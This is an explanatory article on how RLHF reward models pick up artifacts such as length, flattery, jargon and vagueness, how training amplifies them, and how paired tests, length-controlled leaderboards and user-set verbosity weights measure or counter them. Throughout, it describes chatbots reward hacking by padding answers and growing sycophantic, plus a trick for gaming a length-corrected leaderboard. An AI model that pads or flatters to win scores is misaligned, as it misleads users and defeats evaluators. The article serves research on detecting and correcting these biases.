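# Turning known reward-model artifacts into user-facing controls

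## How learned rewards acquire artifacts, and what it means to make one adjustable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots such as ChatGPT to give answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate model, called a reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Many reward models also learn to give answers higher scores for length, flattery or a confident tone, beyond what the people who made the comparisons would want on reflection. These overscored features are called artifacts. They are a form of misspecification, the general term for a mismatch between what the training reward favors and what designers or users want.

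Some of the properties that researchers list as training errors are now also chatbot settings. A menu option, or a parameter that programmers pass to the model, lets people choose longer or shorter answers, or a warmer or cooler manner. Whether it makes sense to offer such a setting depends on how the property got into the reward. Answer length is a good example because it is easy to count and researchers have measured it in the comparisons, in the reward model's scores and in the finished chatbots.

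### From comparisons to scores

For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers broke every ranking up into pairs, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore has to turn noisy verdicts into scores. The standard tool, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater picks A is

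P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If three in four raters prefer A to B, the formula puts A's score about 1.1 points above B's, because 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) is about 0.75. Only the gap matters, so the scores could be 3.1 and 2.0 or 13.1 and 12.0.

Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected), which is 0.29 if the model gave the chosen answer a 75% chance and 1.39 if it gave it 25%. The formula has no term for helpfulness or accuracy. The reward model receives two texts and the rater's choice, and any property of the texts that helps predict that choice will lower the penalty.

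### From scores to a trained chatbot

The developer next adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Unchecked, this would carry the chatbot into text unlike anything the raters saw, where the scores mean little. The training objective therefore includes a charge for leaving the starting point. Training maximizes

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known form of the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

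starting probability × e^(score / β)

The exponential turns a small skew into a large one. For example, a chatbot might have only two possible answers to a question, one short and one long, and start out giving each half the time. If 55.7% of raters pick the long one, Bradley-Terry scores it 0.23 higher than the short one. With β at 1, the trained chatbot gives the long answer 55.7% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1 the share is 91%, and with β at 0.04 it is 99.7%.

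That is a toy calculation, but 55.7% and 0.04 come from a real experiment. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, in which the longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs. After training, the average answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Between answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained, so nearly all of it had come from writing more. On a set of technical questions, about half of the gain remained in the same comparison, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the data.

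Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a feature grows in this way if it tends to go with high scores (more exactly, with high values of the exponential weight) among the answers that the starting model already gives. If the starting model almost always or almost never shows the feature, there is little variation for optimization to act on. They tested the idea on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. On prompts where a reward model scored agreement with a user's mistake above correction, on average, sampling several answers and keeping the top scorer produced more agreement, and the effect grew with the number of samples. On the other prompts, the same procedure produced less agreement. When optimization is very strong, a few rare answers with extreme scores may reverse the direction that the average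 predicts.

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot raises its score by exploiting a misspecified reward instead of doing the task better. A mild example is padding an answer that was already complete.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose raters want complete answers, and complete answers usually run longer. If the more complete answer is also the longer one in every pair, a reward model that scores completeness and one that counts words fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not tell them apart. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many different rewards explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

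The two reward models disagree only about answers that are rare in the data, such as long padded ones and short complete ones. Training against the word counter pushes the chatbot towards the long padded ones. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports this pattern in three test tasks. The learned reward looked close to the true one on the training data but still produced bad behaviour once a system optimized it, and irrelevant features made this failure more likely.

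Better-balanced data only sometimes corrects a reward model's length bias. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model then predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On a set of synthetic dialogues, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The researchers also tracked individual pairs during training and found that the reward model stayed close to undecided on most of them. When it did confidently prefer one answer, rightly or wrongly, that answer was usually the longer one. The reward model seems to rely on length because it is easy to learn.

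A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are shorter on average. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one on comparisons where the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, counting the prompt. Its scores on a separate benchmark still had a 0.53 correlation with length. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better, and their corrected model only reduced it to 0.47.

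Developers have since tried to correct the bias towards length, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model favoured the longer versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter verbosity, scored them lower, sometimes below concise answers that were wrong.

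### Where a skew comes from

At least three different groups of raters could produce the 55.7% figure, and the Bradley-Terry formula assigns all of them the same gap of 0.23.

In one group, everyone values something that takes more words to provide. Li and colleagues point out that developers usually instruct raters to choose the more informative answer, and informative answers tend to be longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, so zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target. The right length also varies with the question. The rating guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons, define verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for, so one answer can count as verbose and another of the same length as succinct. A good default, meaning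 the model's behavior when nobody has changed a setting, should fit the length to the question.

A second possibility is that raters differ, with 55.7% always wanting the long answer and 44.3% always wanting the short one. Such differences are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined cases where raters had disagreed and found that verbosity was among the causes in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in another. Standard reward models still gave these pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which all raters agreed.

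When such raters are pooled, the reward model has no information about which rater gave which verdict. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each would win against the alternatives, regardless of how strongly raters feel. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most raters have no use for information about a grant for low-income students, so training suppresses it, and the few who need it lose a great deal. In the toy calculation above, with β at 0.04, the 44.3% who want short answers would almost never get one.

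Reward models may also favor length even though no rater cares about it. Hurried raters may take length as a sign of effort, or the reward model may pick it up because it is easy to learn and roughly tracks quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar origin for vagueness, because broad statements are harder to prove false and so raters mark them down less often. They also found that reward models rely on such features more than people do, a shortcut no rater would endorse if it were described to them.

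A setting directly addresses differences in taste by letting each user say what they want. It does much less about a shortcut the reward model has learned. Someone who picks "short" will see less padding, but the reward that taught the chatbot to pad has not changed, and everyone who keeps the default still gets all the padding. Most real skews are probably a mixture of differing tastes and shortcuts, and the comparisons alone are not enough to determine the proportions.

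### Three ways to build the control

The easiest method is to put an instruction in the prompt. The user types "answer briefly", or the developer adds a similar sentence to the text the model reads before each conversation. This works because training has already taught chatbots to follow such requests. InstructGPT, for example, kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than its predecessor GPT-3. The instruction works against the artifact without changing the model's parameters or the reward.

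Conditional training builds the control into the model by training it to behave differently depending on an instruction or value in its input. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) similarly treats alignment as learning to reach a stated goal, and relabels instructions to fit what the model produced. An answer that failed an instruction to write two sentences can then serve as a good example of writing two paragraphs. The risk is that the model also learns other differences between the examples. If the short answers in the training data were also the careless ones, the model may learn that "short" means careless.

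The remaining method puts a weight on part of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues, for instance, trained models on

score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ at 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 4, every additional hundred tokens has to earn four points of score in some other way. This changes the reward itself, which a prompt instruction cannot do. It can also be hard to train with. A different length penalty, which Singhal and colleagues tried, worked on only one of their three datasets; on the other two the score failed to rise at all. And λ is normally the developer's choice, made before training. To hand it to users, a developer has to train several models, or train one model that takes the weight as an input.

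### What to ask of a setting

A setting hides the error if the default, or some other feature, remains wrong while the control appears to have fixed the problem. Testing for this involves comparing the answers at the default setting with what people prefer on reflection, then moving the control and measuring what it was never meant to change, such as accuracy, agreement with the user, or calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Researchers call these unintended changes off-target effects. One length penalty, for example, made a model overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature, so the test has to include answers that the trained model writes.

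A setting may also legitimize an error by presenting it as a choice. The test is to describe plainly what each position of the control does, including its drawbacks, and ask whether an informed user would pick it. Many people would pick "more detail and examples", but nobody would pick "the same content in twice the words" or "more agreement, including when you are wrong". If the control is labelled like the first but the model behaves like one of the others, the label presents a fault as a choice. Where tastes do differ, calling the feature a choice is accurate.

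The last question is whether the setting makes the error measurable. One can test this by holding the prompts fixed, stepping the control through its positions, and recording the target feature and any other features of interest. If the results change steadily and repeat on a second run, the effect can be read like a dose-response curve. A numerical weight works well because it has a true zero and even steps. "Be concise" is less precise because it may change tone and content along with length, in which case the curve mixes several effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested reward models with pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. They had a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both answers in the pair showed the effects of rewriting.

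## Telling an artifact from a preference: paired tests and adjusted rankings

When longer answers win 55.7% of comparisons, people may like length itself or something that tends to come with it. A paired test separates the two by changing one feature of an answer and checking which version people and the reward model rate higher. An adjusted ranking keeps the answers unchanged and uses a regression to subtract the feature's influence from the results.

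### Rewriting answers to isolate a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran paired tests on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Sycophancy needs an opinion to agree with, so the researchers generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about language technology research, where the researchers considered a preference for vague answers a clear flaw.

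GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the original answers and rewrote each one twice, first adding the feature and then taking it out again. The two rewrites form a pair. For length, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which is hard to do. In the paper's sample, a lengthened sentence about exercise also gains a new fact (at least 30 minutes a day) and some technical vocabulary (cortisol). A result for one feature may therefore be partly due to another.

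Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. Four reward models and three LLM evaluators then judged the same pairs. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. The evaluators were general-purpose chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) prompted to pick the better answer.

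### Skew and miscalibration

The study reports two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favors the version with more of the feature:

skew = pairs where the model favors the version with the feature / all pairs

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose different versions:

miscalibration = pairs where the model and the majority disagree / all pairs

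People have a skew too, and a good reward model should come close to it. Ideally, its miscalibration, meaning the gap between its skew and theirs, should be zero. This sense of miscalibration is unrelated to the calibration of a chatbot's stated confidence.

Suppose there are ten pairs, each with a flattering and a plain version. The reward model scores the flattering version higher in pairs 1 to 5, and most people prefer it in pairs 4 to 8. Each favors the flattering version in five pairs, so both have a skew of 50%. But they disagree on six pairs (1 to 3 and 6 to 8), so miscalibration is 60%.

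Miscalibration also needs a baseline. If a model favors the feature in a share m of pairs and people in a share h, with no connection between their choices, they will disagree on

m × (1 − h) + h × (1 − m)

of the pairs. With m and h both at 50%, that is 50%. With both at 90% it is only 18%, because two judges who nearly always make the same choice will seldom conflict, whether or not either has read the answers.

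### Results for the five features

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 15%. The models favored the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. Two judges choosing independently at that rate would disagree on 19% of pairs, so most of the agreement reflects a shared general preference for lists rather than an ability to identify the questions where prose is better.

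Miscalibration exceeded 50% on both jargon and vagueness. The reward models scored the jargon-heavy version higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on 48.5% of pairs, by the formula above, so the reward models' scores carried almost no information about which version people would choose. The reward models scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs, also well above the human rate.

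For length, the reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people favored it in 33.7%. In the WebGPT comparisons, where answers differed in many ways at once, people chose the longer answer more often than not. The two results are not strictly comparable because the raters and questions were different, but they are consistent with the idea that people mostly want what longer answers tend to contain.

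Sycophancy resembles the ten-pair example. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. But people and reward models disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LLM evaluators picked the agreeable version much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with LLM evaluators may therefore be adding sycophancy to the reward.

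The human judges also disagreed with each other, especially about length and sycophancy. The agreement rates in the paper imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three judges agreed on about 57% for vagueness and 42% for structure, but only 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree 25% of the time, though the judges could also answer "tie", which makes full agreement harder. Even so, the majority for length and sycophancy was usually two people against one, so some of what the study counts as a reward model's error is disagreement among people.

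To see where the skews came from, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of two answers used a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time, but people preferred jargon in only 20.9% of the paired tests. Experts use more jargon and tend to know more, so in ordinary data answers with jargon may win because they are better informed. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when little else differs between two answers.

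They also correlated the amount of each feature with the verdicts on the rewritten pairs. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models clearly favored these features while people mildly disliked them.

### Retraining the reward models

As a remedy, the researchers added training examples in which only the rejected answer has the feature. They took Skywork comparisons where neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the original verdict. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to retrain a reward model.

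Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The gains were uneven, as the changes in percentage points show, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
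| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The drop in miscalibration is clearly distinguishable from chance only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often but hardly got better at choosing it in the right cases. The treatment may have done slight harm for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not been overusing before.

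The retrained models scored about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The researchers call RewardBench a coarse measure of usefulness. It also tests models on fixed answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on such tests cannot certify a repair.

### Which features make sensible settings

It seems reasonable for a developer to use lists by default and let people turn them off, since people usually prefer lists and reward models score them higher, but about one in ten judgments favored prose. A switch may not be the best way to handle those cases, though. No participant judged more than three of the structure pairs, so the study can't show whether some people always prefer prose or some questions suit it better. If it depends on the question, a chatbot that detected those questions and answered them in prose would help more than a switch that applies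 to every answer.

A vagueness setting is much harder to defend. The judges wanted specific answers to technical questions, and they agreed with one another more about vagueness than about any other feature. However, the judges were the researchers, who had already classed vagueness as a fault, and their rewriting prompt asked for answers that would "seem broad in scope" without much detail. People sometimes want a short overview of a large subject. A control labeled "overview" could serve them well if it selected the most important points, but if it only removed details, it would present a fault as a legitimate option.

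Most participants disagreed with the reward model about jargon, but that does not rule out a jargon setting. The participants were members of the public, and the jargon-heavy versions came from a prompt that asked for language suited to technically proficient readers, so an engineer might well have chosen differently. The result is good evidence that a jargon-heavy default would suit few people, but it is little evidence about whether some would switch it on. The same applies to length, since participants preferred the longer version in a third of the verdicts even though the extra words were meant to add nothing.

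Agreement with the majority also doesn't show that a feature is good for people. The reward models' preference for flattery was normal by overall rates, since people also chose the flattering version half the time. But whether a preference is an artifact depends on what people would want on reflection, and these participants were paid a dollar for a task of three or four minutes and never had to act on an answer. Retraining made the reward models somewhat less favorable to flattery, which registered as a slight deterioration on the study's measure because it moved them further from the majority. Finding out whether people are better off with less flattery would require experiments that track how it affects them.

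### Adjusting a ranking for length

Leaderboards rank chatbots by how often their answers win, without adjusting for length, so a developer can raise a chatbot's rank by making it write more. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test, a chatbot answers 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so its standard score was 50% by definition. Its score rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

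To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot's answer wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

The function logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term is the chatbot's general strength relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. It reaches 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. φ is the judge's bonus for length, which the researchers estimate separately for each chatbot.

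They then set the length part to zero and compute the win rate again. For example, a chatbot might have a model term of −0.4, a φ of 0.8 and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. On an instruction of neutral difficulty, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives the chatbot a 55% chance of winning. Without the length part, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

With this correction, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in common, this improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, climbed 20 places, while several open models tuned on preference data dropped eight. Dubois and colleagues consider these drops consistent with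 developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The correction can also be gamed. A developer could cut a chatbot's worst answers down to a few characters and leave the good ones unchanged. Bad answers would then always be short, so the regression would attribute their losses to length and discount them. When the researchers tried this on GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%.

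### What the zero stands for

Setting the length part to zero estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This estimate depends on the answers the chatbots actually gave. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training from preferences, points out that each chatbot must therefore produce at least some long and some short answers, a requirement statisticians call positivity. AlpacaEval does not check for it. If a chatbot's answers are always twice as long as the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate and may do so badly. The paper suggests prompting such a chatbot for shorter or longer answers, which a verbosity setting would also do.

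If longer answers win because they contain more information, the regression attributes some of the effect of content to length, and subtracting the length effect penalizes thorough chatbots. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Hu and colleagues, who argue that longer answers do win mainly for this reason. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, avoids the extrapolation by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, but it still cannot show which length a user would have wanted.

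A good length-controlled score therefore does not mean a chatbot writes answers of the right length, because the adjustment removes the bonus for padding but does not penalize it. Borisov and colleagues measure padding directly, on 304 requests for which a very short answer is enough, such as the name of a capital city or a one-line command. They write the shortest sufficient answer to each and count how many more characters a chatbot uses. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by a factor of about ten. This method works only where people can agree on what is sufficient, and for most questions they would not.

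### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena converts its visitors' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, so human voters have the role that GPT-4 has in AlpacaEval. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to that calculation: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The probability that answer A wins became

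logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × heading difference + …)

with one γ for each feature. The differences are proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or about 0.33. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, each γ is the same for all chatbots. A chatbot that only ever writes long answers is then less of a problem, because the regression can learn the effect of length from the others, but it has to assume that extra length impresses voters equally whoever writes it.

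Length mattered far more than the formatting features. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published an adjusted ranking beside the ordinary one, and visitors could switch the adjustment on. In the adjusted ranking, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. For example, a chatbot that sets out its reasoning step by step writes longer answers and also better ones, and the regression cannot correctly separate the effect of length from that of quality.

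The team later extended the method to tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added the number of emojis and a tone rating, which a Google model assigned on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their contests with neutral ones. Adding both to the adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. The Llama model had already caused a dispute. In an April 2025 statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

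Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of contests. Arena, as the site is now called, thinks the likely reason is that some users ask the chatbot to insult them. In those cases the tone is part of the request, so an adjustment that removes credit for tone also removes credit for doing what the user asked. A ranking that treats every stylistic advantage as bias will undervalue chatbots that adapt their style well, and a style setting is supposed to make that adaptation possible.

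### How the leaderboard treats style now

The style adjustment began as an option, but LLM Reference, an independent tracking site, now labels the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the default on its *Chatbot Arena* page. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can still compare the two. It has also released the code, including the part that handles style.

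Search was an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, and the team wanted to study the effect first. This caution is sensible, since a γ that describes how length influences votes on casual questions may be quite wrong for answers that have to report and cite sources.

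In May 2026 Arena used the same technique for two biases of a different kind. In battles that it had started inserting into ordinary one-to-one chats, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. A preference for lists may well be worth serving, unlike a preference for the left side of the screen, but the regression treats both the same way. It measures how much a feature sways votes, and people have to decide whether that influence is an error. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this when they write that what counts as a confounder "is to some extent up to our interpretation".

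Style control also affects which settings developers choose for Arena. Arena's April 2026 policy lets a developer choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A developer can use it to ask for long, cheerful answers, but the default ranking now discounts their length and most of their formatting.

Arena's *Product Changelog* records two additions from July 2026. The first ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by votes, which measures part of the substance directly. The second, AutoEval, uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. It supplies proxy votes for newly released models until enough human votes have arrived. For models released after April 2026, the correlation between AutoEval's ranking and the live-vote ranking was above 0.98.

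That is strong evidence that AutoEval can predict the leaderboard, but weaker evidence that the reward model rewards the same qualities that voters value. A reward model that relies on a shortcut can still predict votes well if good models also tend to write in the style it rewards. Paired tests like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues would show whether the reward model gives lists, length or flattery more weight than voters do.

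## Verbosity as a reward dimension whose weight the user sets

A leaderboard can subtract the effect of length after people have voted. In training, a developer can instead score verbosity separately and let each user set its weight. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, do this with a method called Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which makes verbosity a second part of the reward. They describe verbosity as a bias that RLHF-trained chatbots exploit, and also describe a user who likes concise answers and is poorly served by a reward that reflects the average user. The first problem is a learned shortcut and the second is a difference in taste, but DPA handles both with the same user-set weight.

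### How the method works

DPA uses ratings, which score each answer on several attributes, instead of comparisons, which only record the winner. The ratings came from two public datasets. In HelpSteer, human annotators rated 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts on attributes such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

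The reward model is a version of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with ten outputs, one for each attribute in the two datasets. Training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs and the ratings. DPA then uses a helpfulness score, which averages four UltraFeedback attributes rated by GPT-4, and a verbosity score, which comes from HelpSteer's human ratings.

The user states a preference as a direction (v₁, v₂), where v₁² + v₂² = 1, and the reward for an answer is

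total = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

The direction (1, 0) rewards only helpfulness, while (0.8, −0.6) gives up some helpfulness for brevity. A fixed length penalty works much like a verbosity weight v₂ that the developer sets once, before training.

Training consists of four rounds of selection and fine-tuning. The researchers draw five random directions for each prompt, and the model writes 16 answers for each direction. They keep the answer with the highest total under that direction, then fine-tune the model on the kept answers with the direction written into the system prompt. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), which builds on DPA, prints its adapted version of this prompt, which states that the response should "maximize weighted rating", followed by the sum with both weights filled in. Because the model sees different directions paired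 with different winning answers, it learns what the weights mean.

In SteerLM, an earlier method, users request target scores instead of setting weights. Someone might ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1, which may be impossible. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that SteerLM's answers to such requests can be unpredictable. Setting weights avoids this problem because the user is only requesting the best available trade-off.

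### Two answers under two settings

Suppose answer A scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.9 on verbosity, and answer B scores 0.7 and 0.2.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Total at (1, 0) | Total at (0.87, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

A scores higher under the first setting and B under the second. A's total under the second setting is 0.87 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.25.

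A scores 0.1 higher than B on helpfulness and 0.7 higher on verbosity, so B wins once the penalty on verbosity exceeds one seventh of the weight on helpfulness, at about (0.99, −0.14). DPA samples its training directions uniformly by angle between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), and B would win in about 82% of that range.

### Results on Mistral-7B

Zephyr-β, a chatbot that started from the same checkpoint as DPA and trained on the same UltraFeedback data, used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On 2,000 held-out prompts, DPA scored higher on helpfulness than Zephyr-β, SteerLM or the starting checkpoint at comparable levels of verbosity. Each round of DPA training improved the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity.

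Those scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training answers, so they are only weak evidence that people would prefer the answers, though they are good evidence that the control works as designed. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences differ from their reward model's. The judge's bias toward long answers may also have counted against the settings that ask for short ones.

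The evaluation included no human raters. The researchers also warn that if the reward model is biased, DPA may make the bias worse.

### What the verbosity ratings measure

HelpSteer's verbosity score measures an answer's length against what the prompt calls for, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, rather than by word count. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for the successor dataset, which derive mainly from the original ones. A 0 means the answer contains nothing beyond what the user asked for, a 2 means it is neither especially long nor short for that prompt, and a 4 means it is particularly lengthy. In one example, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets a 0 for verbosity, while an eight-word sentence with the same content gets a 2 and loses a point on helpfulness.

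A linear weight doesn't suit this scale well. Someone who wants answers of ordinary length wants a 2, but a negative weight keeps rewarding lower scores, down to 0, and only the helpfulness score stops the answer from getting too short. With a target, the user can request a 2 directly. When Wang, Dong and colleagues used SteerLM, they got better answers by requesting 2 for both verbosity and complexity than by requesting 4 for both.

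The guidelines also give a 4, the top score, both to answers that are long because they repeat themselves and to answers that are long because of "rich and insightful detail". A negative weight therefore penalizes useful detail as heavily as padding, unless the helpfulness score makes up the difference.

HelpSteer2's annotators agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement in the final data was 0.55 for verbosity and 0.79 for helpfulness. HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per answer, while the original HelpSteer, which DPA used, had one.

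The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines use a similar scale from 1 to 5 and tell annotators that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on which answer they prefer. Annotators should instead count irrelevant detail against coherence and missing information against correctness. If two answers are otherwise tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. Even so, 31.2% of their written justifications contain a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough". Some of those words may describe content, but people seem to find it hard to discuss quality without mentioning length.

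### Why a weight of zero is not neutral

Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the direction (1, 0) as a "pure focus on helpfulness", which is accurate only if the helpfulness score contains no bonus for length. They note that the helpfulness and verbosity scores are positively correlated, so training for helpfulness tends to increase verbosity. For this reason they never train with a positive verbosity weight.

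The following derivation is an original illustration and does not come from the DPA paper. Suppose that

helpfulness = quality + a × length

where length is the verbosity score and a is the undeserved bonus for each unit of it. Then

total = v₁ × (quality + a × length) + v₂ × length

total = v₁ × quality + (v₁ × a + v₂) × length

With v₂ at zero, length still has a weight of v₁ × a. The neutral setting is therefore v₂ = −a × v₁, which brings the total weight on length to zero.

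If a is 0.2, answer A's quality is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62, and answer B's is 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.66. B is better, but A wins at (1, 0). The neutral direction is about (0.98, −0.20), where B wins by 0.65 to 0.61. The error also shifts the weight on length at every other position. At (0.87, −0.5), for example, the actual weight is 0.87 × 0.2 − 0.5, or about −0.33.

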